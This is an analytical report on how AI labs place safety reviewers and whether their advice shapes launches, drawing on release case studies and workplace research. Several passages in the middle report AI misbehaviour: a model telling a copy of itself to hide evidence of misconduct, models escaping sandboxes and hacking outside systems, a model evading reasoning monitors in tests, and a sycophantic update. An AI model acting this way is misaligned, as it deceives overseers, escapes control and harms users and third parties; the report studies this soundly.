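Real launches aren't random, because managers plan them, and planning reduces delays. If every review took the same time, the average turnaround at 9.5 requests would drop from two months to just over one. If requests also arrived at even intervals, none would have to wait. But launches still bunch together. Anthropic released no models between 17 February and 16 April 2026, but three between 22 September and 7 October.

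A two-month wait is unlikely to last at a company that ships every few weeks, because somebody will shorten the reviews. To decide on 12 requests a month as quickly as it once decided on eight, the team would have to work fast enough to finish 14 a month, which means spending 29% less time on each.

### Late faults and fixed launch dates

METR's work on GPT-5 shows how little time a late finding can leave. METR received access on 10 July 2025, worked for about three weeks and shared preliminary results on 1 August, miclchen reports. OpenAI released the model on 7 August. If METR had found something serious, OpenAI would have had to deal with it in six days or delay the launch.

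Whether six days is enough depends on the fault. If a model will give dangerous laboratory advice, engineers may be able within days to add a filter that blocks such answers. Changing what the model has learned requires more training and another round of tests, which can take weeks. By then, the marketing and customers' plans are also in place. Late repairs therefore plausibly cost more, although labs don't usually publish those costs.

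Early review has drawbacks too. A half-trained model differs from the one customers will use, so some early results won't hold for the final version and reviewers will have to repeat the work. Even METR's test of GPT-4.5, a week before release, used an earlier checkpoint, a version saved before OpenAI had finished the model. A lab that wants confidence in the product it ships needs some testing at the end, whoever does it.

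Launch dates are less fixed than they would need to be for the argument to hold. Google missed its June 2026 date for Gemini 3.5 Pro and said it would launch the model "as soon as it's ready", according to 9to5Google's *What Google has teased about Gemini 4* (2026). OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 two months after GPT-5.5, but only in a limited preview at first. The wider release depended on US government sign-off, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 in limited preview pending US goverment sign off*. It followed on 9 July. Companies can also withdraw a model after launch. Anthropic suspended access to Claude Fable 5 three days after its June launch, during a dispute with the US government, and restored it 19 days later.

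Release dates can move, but a lab's own safety reviewers don't seem to have caused any of these delays. The US government was responsible for two of them, and Google was still testing its model with partners. In other cases, such as GPT-4o in 2024, the lab kept to its date and compressed the tests. Anthropic's decision in November 2026 to pause general releases of new advanced models is a better example of a lab slowing down for safety, though its chief executive announced it. The claim about fixed dates is probably most accurate when the only people asking for more time are reviewers who can't require it.

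### Other ways to close the gap

Even if all four claims are true, they don't show that a lab should embed its safety staff. Take the team with 12 requests a month and the capacity for ten. Any of these changes would bring its average back to half a month:

- hire enough reviewers to finish 14 a month;
- sort requests by risk and send only the eight most serious for full review;
- release less often, so that only eight requests arrive.

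A central team could add reviewers, sort models by risk, or slow releases without moving its staff into development teams, but each option has drawbacks. Experienced reviewers have to stop reviewing to train new ones. Sorting fails if someone classifies a dangerous model as low-risk. Slowing releases costs money and may lose customers to a competitor.

Embedding could also shorten the review queue. A reviewer who has worked beside the developers for months already knows how the model was built and asks fewer questions at the end. Some faults, like the deleted files at the invented lab Alder, never become review requests.

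However, splitting up a team also makes queues worse. Suppose the ten-a-month team, which receives eight requests a month, becomes two embedded teams that can each finish five and each receive four. By the same formula, the average turnaround time doubles from half a month to a month, because one team can now be idle while the other has a backlog. To return to half a month, each team would have to finish six reviews a month, a gain of 20%. If the original team were split five ways, each part would have to work 80% faster. The formula overstates the loss somewhat, since it treats the central team as working on one request at a time. Still, it suggests that embedding speeds up review when a lab has a few large product groups and knowledge of the product matters a lot, and that it may slow review down when a lab spreads a small staff across many groups.

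None of this settles what happens when a reviewer objects and the developers disagree. An embedded safety engineer might learn in March about a fault in a model due in June. Fixing it takes less work in March, which makes the engineer more persuasive, but the head of the group can still say no. Chen promised safety staff a role in "shaping" launch decisions, but the merger did not change who makes the final decision at OpenAI. According to The Next Web, Chen wants to bring safety in from the start so that it isn't just a final checkpoint before launch. A lab could do that and keep a strong checkpoint. If it gives up the checkpoint in exchange, its safety staff will know more about the models but may have less power to stop a launch.

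### Risks that arise before a launch

Some harm can happen before a model is released to the public. Thieves can copy a model's weights as soon as training produces them. Staff may also use a new model on the company's own code for weeks before anyone outside has access, and a model that behaves badly there could damage internal systems or tamper with research on its successor. A review just before launch, however well staffed, takes place after these risks have begun. METR's GPT-5 report said that key threats can arise before public deployment and that developers should ideally assess the risks of further development before or during training.

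OpenAI extensively monitored its internal use of GPT-5.6, found relevant incidents and shared information about them with METR. According to METR (2026), these included attempts by the model to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. The model also tried to deceive people or get round restrictions at a higher rate. METR worries that if a later model shows fewer such incidents, it may have learned to avoid the monitoring rather than become better behaved. METR considers it impossible to distinguish between these explanations with traditional testing before release, because doing so requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

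Axios, citing Wired, also reports that OpenAI's most powerful models escaped their sandboxes, the sealed-off environments meant to contain them, and hacked other organisations' systems. It is unclear from that account whether OpenAI had released the models by then. If it had not, a review timed to the public launch would have come after the attacks, however fast it was.

This is a better reason for early involvement than the pace of releases, since it would apply even to a lab that launched one model a year. But it concerns when reviewers look and what they can see, and they don't need to report to the head of research for either. METR, which is outside the company, learned about the GPT-5.6 incidents because OpenAI chose to share them. A central safety team with its own access to the monitoring logs wouldn't have to wait for anyone to share them.

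## What happened when safety advice met a launch date?

Outsiders know who gave what advice, and how the company responded, for only a handful of releases. In the cases from 2022 to 2025, Microsoft or OpenAI gave users access to a model without a review, after a hurried one, or despite the doubts of people who had tried it. In 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release and OpenAI slowed its work on Astra because each model was so good at hacking. In these cases, no safety team is known to have stopped a launch that senior managers wanted. Most of the evidence comes from journalists' unnamed sources, testimony in a lawsuit and the companies' own statements.

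### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft and OpenAI established the processes of their joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021. Any model that reached an agreed capability threshold was supposed to go to the board before its first release or before either company used it in another product. In 2023, Microsoft said the board had already reviewed several frontier models, including GPT-4.

In 2022, Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India without telling them what they were using or getting the board's clearance. The New Yorker reported this in April 2026 after more than 100 interviews, according to Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test. Microsoft first denied the story, then confirmed it.

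Microsoft's description of the board and the New Yorker's report can both be true. The board could have reviewed GPT-4 before its public release in March 2023 and still have had no say over the test a few months earlier. A list of reviewed models would then include GPT-4, even though people in India had used it before the review. The board had more formal power than an advisory group, because Microsoft was supposed to wait for its clearance, but Microsoft had the model and could put it online on its own.

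It is hard to say what harm followed. Fortune (2023) reported that users in India seemed to have received disturbing replies from Bing's chatbot months before it told a New York Times columnist that it loved him. GPT-4 may not have written those replies, since Microsoft told Semafor that it had been testing a chat feature based on earlier models in India since late 2020. OpenAI also warned Microsoft about "inaccurate or bizarre" answers before Bing Chat's launch in February 2023, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat's unhinged responses*. Microsoft launched it anyway. OpenAI was advising on another company's product, and there is no sign that it could hold back the release.

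OpenAI's use of safety boards came up in May 2026, during the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Mira Murati, its former chief technology officer, testified that Sam Altman had wrongly told her that the legal team had cleared a new model to bypass an internal safety board, according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. Musk's lawyer contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. David Schizer, a governance expert paid by Musk's side, said that if the lawyer's account was true, no board could accept such conduct, even if the model proved safe, The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. The jury sided with OpenAI, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). Musk's suit was about whether OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission, so the verdict doesn't settle whether anyone skipped a review.

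The Mendocino Voice also covered the testimony of Natasha McCauley, who left OpenAI's board in November 2023. She said the directors "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". A board with such doubts can't make much use of a power to overrule the chief executive. A month after she left, OpenAI announced its Safety Advisory Group, which would send safety reports to the company's leaders and the board at the same time, ETV Bharat reported. The directors would no longer depend on the chief executive to pass the reports on.

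### One week to test GPT-4o

GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was OpenAI's first big chance to use those new procedures. The company's leaders set the launch date, and testers then had to fit the evaluations for catastrophic risk into one week, according to a Washington Post investigation that the Sun Journal republished. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. Three people told the Post that some members of the safety team felt pressure to hurry, and one of the three said, "We basically failed at the process."

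A member of the Preparedness team, which ran the tests, gave the Post a more favourable account. He had seen in April that time would be short and had raised this with company leaders, including Murati. They agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team rehearsed for several weeks and had human evaluators ready in different cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to analyse the results.

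The fallback was sensible because a team that finds a fault a few days before a launch usually has to ask for a delay, and here it could have asked for a different version instead. But it only helped if the tests found something. It offered no protection against a danger that testers would have needed a second week to notice, and nobody seems to have had the power to insist on that week.

OpenAI launched on time. Its spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. She said OpenAI had initially held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work. The Preparedness team member thought the week was long enough to complete the tests, but he called the timing "squeezed" and said the team had agreed not to do it that way again.

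The employees who complained had expected GPT-4o to pass the safety tests, but they objected to OpenAI treating the tests as an afterthought. Jan Leike made a similar complaint when he resigned days after the launch. The case is good evidence that the launch date determined how long the review took, but much weaker evidence that OpenAI released a dangerous model.

### The 2025 report on testing time

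Held told the Post that OpenAI would allow more time in future. On 11 April 2025, less than a year after the GPT-4o launch, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups just days to assess its models. The newspaper had spoken to eight people familiar with the testing, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* adds that testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. A current tester told the Financial Times that the change was "reckless".

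OpenAI replied that automation had made testing more efficient. That could explain much of the reduction, since a computer can run thousands of test questions overnight. Six months is also a long period to compare against, because OpenAI released flagship models far less often when GPT-4 came out.

Automation doesn't explain why OpenAI didn't run some tests. Some dangerous abilities appear only after fine-tuning (extra training on a narrow subject), which a determined attacker might do. The Financial Times found that OpenAI had tested fine-tuned versions of only its older, less capable models, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini, then a recent model, gave a fine-tuning result for GPT-4o but none for newer models. A former technical employee also criticised the practice of testing checkpoints rather than finished models. OpenAI said its checkpoints were nearly identical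 to the final models.

The public accounts of this episode describe the conditions testers worked under, mostly through unnamed sources. They don't link the episode to a particular release that a safety team opposed. If the eight sources are right, reviewers were losing some of their ability to find problems, regardless of how much power they had to act on them.

### The update that "felt" slightly off

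Two weeks after the Financial Times report, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and tried to please them in more worrying ways, such as encouraging their anger or urging them to act on impulse. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. The case is unusually well documented because OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company weighed its testers' doubts.

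The update combined several changes to the model's training. One rewarded the kinds of answers that ChatGPT users had given a thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer a chatbot that agrees with them. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A reviewer who examined the changes one at a time could have approved them all, so this is also a reason to test the finished model.

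OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's, people seemed to like it. Some of the internal experts who spent time talking to the model reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time and researchers were working on related problems.

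OpenAI then chose to rely on the numbers over the testers' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, and OpenAI used its tests for problems such as deception mainly to track progress. The testers could therefore report a doubt, but no rule required anyone to resolve it before launch.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see a problem, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, so a fault lasting less than a week could still reach a great many people.

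Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results are good and testers' impressions are the only evidence of a problem. It added sycophancy evaluations to the release process and planned an optional early trial for some updates. It also concluded that there was "no such thing as a 'small' launch". A count of the launches these commitments have since delayed would show how much they matter in practice.

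According to OpenAI, the testers were experienced model designers. They worked close to the product and tried the model before its release, as advocates of embedded teams recommend, but OpenAI still gave their doubts too little weight. More time might have helped them work out what was bothering them, but OpenAI doesn't blame a shortage of time, and it knew about their doubts when it decided to launch.

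### Anthropic withholds Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic said in the model's system card, which reports its safety tests, that it had decided against general release, largely because of these abilities. Instead, it gave access to a small number of partners that maintain important software, on condition that they use the model only for cybersecurity.

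Anthropic wrote in a footnote that the decision did not stem from its formal safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The system card sums up the results for four kinds of catastrophic risk, two involving chemical and biological weapons, one involving misaligned models and one involving automated research. None of the four covered hacking by customers, and Anthropic concluded that all four remained low.

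In this respect Mythos resembles the sycophantic GPT-4o update. In both cases people inside the company noticed a problem, but the rules had no test for it that could block a release, so the outcome depended on decision-makers. Anthropic restricted its model, while OpenAI launched the update. However, the evidence about Mythos was much stronger, since working attacks on real software are harder to dismiss than a feeling that something is off.

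It is also unclear whether Anthropic gave up a planned launch. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic executive Logan Graham, the company had never formally planned to make this version generally available. Anthropic released a safer version in June, and Dianne Penn, its head of product management for research, said the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with it, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The case shows a lab restricting a product for safety reasons, but not safety staff prevailing over a product team that had set a launch date.

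Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of Mythos since 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. The company first held a 24-hour review, its first such review for any model, to check that Mythos was unlikely to damage internal systems. Employees then used it heavily for coding and other work, according to a separate Anthropic risk assessment. Anthropic rated the risk from misaligned behaviour as very low, but higher than for previous models. It also admitted finding oversights late in its evaluations that could have led it to underestimate what the model could do.

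### OpenAI slows Astra

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models had left their test environments and hacked real organisations during routine testing, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). A launch gate would not have caught these failures because they happened before deployment. OpenAI's incident affected how it handled its next flagship model, Astra, although Astra was not the model involved.

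OpenAI paused only part of its work on Astra, and it announced each step publicly:

- On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the highest in its Preparedness Framework. It paused internal work with the model that did not yet meet stricter security controls.
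- On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned training run was still on hold.
- On 28 August it restarted a large training run that it had held back.
- On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level, but judged that its safeguards now reduced the risk enough for release. It limited access to the most advanced hacking abilities, at first to a small group of testers.
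- On 3 September it released the model.

OpenAI acknowledged that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that the expanded monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), OpenAI may be the first frontier lab known to have slowed work on a model because of the model's hacking abilities.

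Launch dates alone barely show that safety work delayed Astra. It came out eight weeks after GPT-5.6, sooner than OpenAI's recent average of nine and a half weeks between flagship models. OpenAI may have planned to release it even earlier, but the original date isn't public.

OpenAI's framework probably helped. It already required safeguards during development for a model at the Critical level, and OpenAI acted before it was sure that Astra belonged there. The company reached its preliminary conclusion on the evening of 6 August and published it the next day. It was enough that staff couldn't show the model was below the threshold; they didn't have to prove it was dangerous. The people who tested the GPT-4o update in 2025 had no such rule, and their uncertainty counted in favour of launching.

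OpenAI applied the same principle to its new monitoring system for training and testing. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Of the powers these cases gave ordinary staff to stop something, this is the clearest, but it covers work inside the company, not the decision to launch.

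Other pressures favoured caution. OpenAI had just had a serious security incident, and US lawmakers were promoting an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to a news report on the website of the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). In its statements, OpenAI doesn't say who proposed the pause, whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended it, or whether any executive objected. A safety team may have won an argument, or everyone may have agreed from the start.

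It is debatable whether the pause was long enough. On the day of the release, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors read for signs of bad behaviour. The model sometimes avoided detection in tests that pushed it to do so. This finding was awkward because the monitors were among the safeguards OpenAI had strengthened for the release. OpenAI answered that Astra was also less likely to misbehave. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's leaders had to weigh the model's better behaviour against the greater difficulty of monitoring it, and they decided to release it.

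### Why the public cases mislead

A safety engineer has more reason to call a newspaper when a manager ignores a fault than when a colleague agrees to fix it. Suppose safety staff at several labs raise 100 objections in a year, and managers act on 80 and overrule 20. If the public learns of half the overruled objections but only one in 20 of the others, it will hear of 14 cases. Managers overruled the objection in ten of those, or 71%, although they overruled only 20% of all objections.

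How often safety advice works is unknown, but leaked stories about internal arguments are likely to make it look less effective than it is. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year before it apologized for sycophancy, and it described the internal debate in detail only for the one that went wrong. Other selection effects make safety advice look more effective. Companies like to announce their own restraint, as both Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2026, and confidentiality agreements can keep failures secret. In June 2024, several current and former OpenAI employees asked AI companies to free their workers from such agreements.

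It is even harder to judge from these cases where a safety team should sit, because the two releases differed in too many ways to isolate the effect of the reporting line. OpenAI moved its safety teams under a research executive in July 2026 and slowed Astra in August. The move may have contributed by giving safety staff the attention of the people who ran the training. But the Critical threshold dates from 2023, and the security incident alone might have been enough to make OpenAI pause. Astra was also far more capable than GPT-4o, which the company had tested in a week under the earlier arrangement.

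Comparing companies doesn't solve the problem. Anthropic restricted Mythos because it had strong evidence of a danger that was easy to explain, whereas OpenAI's testers in 2025 had only a vague unease about a routine update. Anthropic's policy also doesn't say who its safety staff report to, so neither side of the argument about where to place safety teams can cite Mythos as support.

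## What do studies of responsible AI teams find about their influence on products?

In academic studies, staff whose job is to reduce harm from AI products say they can often measure a problem and sometimes get it fixed, but rarely decide whether a product ships. Most of them work in "responsible AI", a label that covers fairness, transparency, privacy and safety. The studies draw on far more people and describe their ordinary work, whereas public cases like the GPT-4o update cover a handful of launches, most of which became known because something went wrong. However, few of the people interviewed work at frontier labs, and researchers have almost never checked their accounts against what happened to the products.

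### Half a decade of research

Deng and colleagues published the broadest review of these studies in August 2026. They started with 45 papers they already knew and searched four computer science databases for terms such as "responsible AI", "harm" and "red teaming". They also searched databases for other disciplines and followed citations until they found no new papers. They included only peer-reviewed papers that drew on people who work on AI in industry, usually through interviews, surveys or workshops. This gave them 161 studies from 2019 to August 2025. Two thirds appeared in 2023 or later, but because publishing takes time, probably few cover anything after early 2025.

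Deng and colleagues describe progress. In the earlier studies, staff who tested a model for bias often did so on their own initiative or after outsiders had complained. Studies since 2023 report dedicated jobs, in-house testing procedures, steering committees and compulsory checklists. Some companies now count good documentation towards employees' performance targets.

Authority and incentives have changed much less. More than 120 of the 161 papers report that companies give responsible AI work lower priority than other AI development. Product teams often set the timetable and budget, which may leave time for only a superficial check. Leaders push back when the work would cost money or delay a launch. Some researchers have proposed algorithm review boards, modelled on the committees that approve research on human subjects. These boards are still rare and often lack clear authority or funding.

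It is also often unclear who is responsible for tasks such as keeping a model's documentation up to date. Deng and colleagues recommend that companies name the people responsible for outcomes, give them staff and a way to escalate concerns, and build their checks into existing product reviews and launch gates. They warn that this work can fail when it starts just before deployment. They base their advice on complaints that recur across the papers, since hardly any study compared companies with and without these arrangements.

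The number of papers doesn't show how many companies were studied, because researchers usually keep employers anonymous and several papers may describe the same few firms. Responsible AI staff also have an obvious reason to say that their work deserves more money. The review's nine authors know the field well, but they aren't outsiders. Five work at Microsoft Research, and all nine had written papers that met the review's criteria.

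### Four smaller studies

Individual studies show the mechanisms more clearly. Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, examined what in a company's structure helps or hinders responsible AI work. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, studied staff who have to persuade product teams without formal authority over them. Ahlawat and colleagues, whose interviews also show where companies place such teams, examined whether new ethics procedures changed any products. *Making the Right Thing* covers an earlier stage, testing whether people would weigh ethical risks when choosing what to build.

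| Study | Fieldwork | Participants | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rakova and colleagues | Late 2019 | 26 people at 19 organisations, 21 of them in the US | Interviews, then a conference workshop with other people |
| Ali and colleagues | Around 2022 | 25 people, mostly current or former responsible AI staff | Interviews, plus about 40 hours at public talks, conferences and webinars |
| Ahlawat and colleagues | February to July 2023 | 26 people in the US, at eight companies | Interviews |
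| *Making the Right Thing* | Published 2025 | 15 AI practitioners in the US, in four teams | Workshops about invented products |

### When product teams can decline help

At many of these companies, product teams could choose whether to work with the ethics staff. Siva (a pseudonym), a director at a large technology company, told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed to consult the company's fairness team because each product team had its own standards and reviewed its own launches. He said ethical problems "rarely surface", though academics had publicly criticised the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms.

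The teams that welcome ethics staff don't necessarily have the riskiest products, and some of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed gave up on teams that were indifferent or irritated. Siva may still have been right about his own products.

Product teams also have less obvious ways to keep reviewers out. A product manager told Ahlawat and colleagues that some release dates stayed secret, even though the manager's group tried to plan around them. Elsewhere, ethics staff could not get a version of the product that matched the one customers used, so they had to write their own programs to collect the product's answers.

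Ethics staff depended on goodwill, so they put a lot of effort into personal relationships. Dave, who worked in trust and safety, told Ali and colleagues that he tried to find out who had the most influence on a team before presenting results to it. Ayesha, a doctoral student who had worked at several technology companies, said she had to message engineers for help, but not too often. (Both names are pseudonyms.) Several people had similarly told Rakova and colleagues in 2019 that coworkers listened to their concerns because they were senior.

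This is a good argument for embedding, since someone who already works with the engineers doesn't need an introduction. But the embedded teams in Ahlawat and colleagues' study still lacked the authority to make decisions, so better relationships only helped them get heard.

Ali and colleagues suggest that frequent reorganisations also break the relationships that ethics staff have built with product teams. Several of their interviewees complained about reorganisations, but the main detailed case is James, who had three bosses during a three-month internship and couldn't find out which projects colleagues had already tried. An intern has few such relationships to lose, so his case is weak evidence for the suggestion. If the suggestion is right, OpenAI's repeated reorganisations could have reduced its safety staff's influence even where nobody lost a job.

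### What launch metrics leave out

Many technology companies guide their teams by a main "North Star" metric, such as monthly users or revenue. Managers judge people by how much they improve it, and a harm that doesn't lower it can go unnoticed. Practitioners told Rakova and colleagues that they had to express their work in terms of clicks, new users or customer losses, and some thought a misleading metric was worse than none.

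The burden of proof then falls on whoever wants to slow something down. James's job was to look for evidence that the company would lose more money by leaving its product alone than by limiting harmful activity on it. He never saw evidence that strong while he was there, and the company's data systems were poorly suited to producing it.

Engineers who were willing to help often wanted a numerical target. When an interviewee in Ali and colleagues' study recommended software for measuring fairness, engineers asked whether the pass mark was 80% or 85%. Neither the law nor the research gave a clear answer. Some product teams also feared that fairness work would make their models less accurate, though Dave said this didn't happen in practice.

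Ahlawat and colleagues found that responsible AI staff had much more control over measuring problems than over fixing them, because measuring requires little from the product team, while a fix may compete with that team's own goals. One ethics team got a fairness measure into its company's A/B testing system, but a member of the team told the researchers that getting people to act on it was a separate matter.

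This is why ethics staff often present their concerns as product quality or legal compliance. One of Ali and colleagues' interviewees rarely used the word "fairness". Legal risk is a more effective argument than product quality. One of Ahlawat and colleagues' interviewees said that a single lawyer who says regulation requires a change can override any number of unhappy executives. Crises also help for a while. An engineer working on information integrity found product teams more cooperative around elections.

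Each of these arguments leaves something out. An appeal to product quality, for example, is weak when a harm affects few users. One product manager said there was "virtually no way" to start fairness work that carried no legal risk and would clearly hurt the product. At another company, a team that moved to legal compliance had less time to give users control over the system.

Concerns about catastrophe at a frontier lab would be hard to justify this way, because a disaster that hasn't happened hasn't driven away any customers. However, written thresholds like OpenAI's give staff something closer to the target the engineers asked for.

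### Compulsory reviews and the veto

Ahlawat and colleagues found that companies with more established ethics work had compulsory reviews before release, with several checkpoints and named people who approved each stage. Some of these reviews began as optional, and ethics staff went "banging on virtual doors" to get teams to take part before company leaders made the reviews mandatory. Product teams had to hand over risk assessments and test results, and some senior leaders read them closely enough to ask about cherry-picked data. Reviewers could require essential fixes before release and leave others for a later version.

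Ahlawat and colleagues concluded that such procedures gave ethics staff more power in negotiations, but the limits were still severe. An applied scientist at a company with well-defined release procedures recalled the instructions for one major launch as "You have 3 months before we ship", regardless of what the ethics staff found. In another dispute, over a generative AI product, ethics staff most wanted to restrict some sensitive requests and answers. The product team refused because it considered the feature exciting to sell, but it accepted more cautious settings in other parts of the system.

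A veto would have given these teams more leverage. In Rakova and colleagues' paper, the case for a veto comes from the workshop, not the interviews. Thirteen groups of four to six people discussed an invented AI company with typical problems. Several groups said the company should first ask whether a system should exist, and that a decision to stop should be final. They wanted to spread this power widely, from employees with whistleblower protection to oversight committees, investors and board members.

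The attendees had a strong interest in responsible AI, and Rakova and colleagues offered the attendees' ideas as a starting point for experiments. The researchers had not seen a veto work at a real company. Giving so many people a veto might also stop good products, which has no consequences for an invented company.

Some ethics staff don't want the final say. Ahlawat and colleagues attribute to nine of their 26 interviewees the view that their main job was to supply accurate analysis and that they lacked the background to decide on trade-offs. Some may have adjusted to having little power, but others seemed to hold this view sincerely. The applied scientist who remembered the three-month deadline was frustrated by the compromises product teams made for speed, but still thought product managers were the right people to decide.

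### Raising risks before anything is built

Staff in these studies had better experiences when product teams came to them early. They told Ali and colleagues that their advice could change the direction of an idea that a team was still working out. But teams often came after training the model, and everyone scrambled to fix it before launch, if it could be fixed.

Late review also affects what reviewers ask for. One interviewee in Ahlawat and colleagues' study said product teams nearly always thought about responsible AI at the very end. This person had learned to focus on fixes that were still possible by then, and spent less time recommending bigger changes such as collecting new data.

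For *Making the Right Thing*, researchers moved the discussion to the point where a company chooses among ideas. The participants, who included designers, data scientists and product managers, played employees of a fictional education company. Each session took 90 minutes and had the following steps:

1. Participants read a one-page description of each product idea, with its data, its users, the people paying for it and anyone else it might affect.
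2. Each person rated the idea as high, medium or low on 15 questions about its value, feasibility, cost and possible harm.
3. The team compared ratings and placed the idea on a chart of risk against benefit.

All four teams judged the same two of the six ideas to be high in risk and low in benefit: a system for grading teachers and one that watched students during exams for signs of cheating. Most rated a career adviser and a programming tutor low in risk and high in benefit. The teams agreed quickly about risks but argued longer about benefits, often because the people who would pay for a product were not the ones it would help.

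Participants' ethical and commercial objections tended to support each other. They thought the exam system would invade students' privacy and would also be expensive and unreliable. With the teacher-grading system, they gave more weight to the harm to teachers than to the benefit to school administrators, even though teachers would neither buy nor use it.

The recruitment notice didn't mention ethics, so it is less likely that only enthusiasts signed up. But the rating sheet included direct questions about biased data, misuse and harm to society, so people didn't have to think of those risks themselves, and no team did the exercise without the sheet. The researchers had also chosen ideas with a range of risks, partly by looking at real AI incidents. The experiment shows that teams can reach similar judgments about fairly clear cases when prompted, but it provides little evidence about whether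 they would cancel a product that their own company wanted.

Most participants said they had no part in deciding which new products their companies made. The few who had a part said that board members or investors often overrode the choice in favour of more ambitious projects. An ethics specialist could therefore join a project at the earliest stage that employees see and still be too late for the main decision.

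### Which older findings still hold

Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 people in 2019, three years before ChatGPT. Of these, 11 did responsible AI work as volunteers, outside their official jobs, and 14 worked on it alone. In several cases, a company created a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models about to be deployed. These findings have dated the most. The 2026 review describes a clear shift since 2023 towards paid specialists and regular procedures, although it also found that their teams were often badly understaffed.

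The older complaints about time, money and priority have lasted better, and Deng and colleagues found them in papers from 2019 to 2025. Deng and colleagues also support the finding that formal structures don't guarantee authority, and warn that new committees and documents can become "symbolic compliance", which satisfies a rule without changing a product. Rakova and colleagues noticed a similar problem in 2019, when some new company processes came with rigid incentives that discouraged people from dealing with the problems they found.

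The findings on reorganisations have weaker support. Deng and colleagues report that some responsible AI roles are fragile and insecure, but they cite Rakova's and Ali's papers as part of the evidence. Both papers are among the 161 reviewed, so the review is not a fully independent check on either.

### What researchers saw and what people told them

Researchers in the four studies never watched a company decide whether to launch a product, so all their evidence about real launches comes from people's memories. Ali and colleagues observed public events, and the workshops for *Making the Right Thing* used invented products. People are unlikely to misremember some direct experiences, such as having three bosses in three months, but their claims about causes are less certain. Several interviewees believed that compulsory early reviews would make their work more successful, and Dave had heard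 that an ethical North Star metric would change everything. Either could be true, but none of them had seen a company make the change and measured the results.

When Ahlawat and colleagues asked about final decisions, participants often admitted that they had little insight into how product teams reached them, so even people close to the work may not know why a product team ignored them. Much of the evidence also comes from a few people. The same applied scientist described the three-month deadline, the disputed feature and the missing test access, and James gave the best examples of both reorganisations and demands for proof.

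Who agrees to be interviewed could bias these findings in either direction. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many refused because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers. People with a grievance may be more willing to talk, but those with the most serious stories may be the least free to do so. Researchers also hear much less from the executives and product managers these teams argue with.

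There are few figures on how often advice goes unfollowed. Ali and colleagues cite a survey by Costanza-Chock and colleagues in which 80% of algorithm auditors said they had made recommendations that nobody carried out. One such recommendation would be enough to count an auditor in the 80%, so the figure doesn't show what share of advice companies reject.

There is even less evidence about frontier labs. Most studies in the 2026 review concern older kinds of machine learning, such as systems that predict or classify. Deng and colleagues say it is unclear whether the findings apply to companies that develop general-purpose models, and they say researchers should study OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. A lab's safety staff may have more influence than a fairness team at a social media company, because they work with the people who train the models and their employer has publicly promised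 to manage catastrophic risks. But safety staff may also face more pressure, because delaying a flagship model costs far more than delaying one feature.

Following the same people over time would help. In one study the review covers, Vaast interviewed 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023. They thought companies had come to take AI ethics more seriously, but this change in their perceptions doesn't show whether products became safer.

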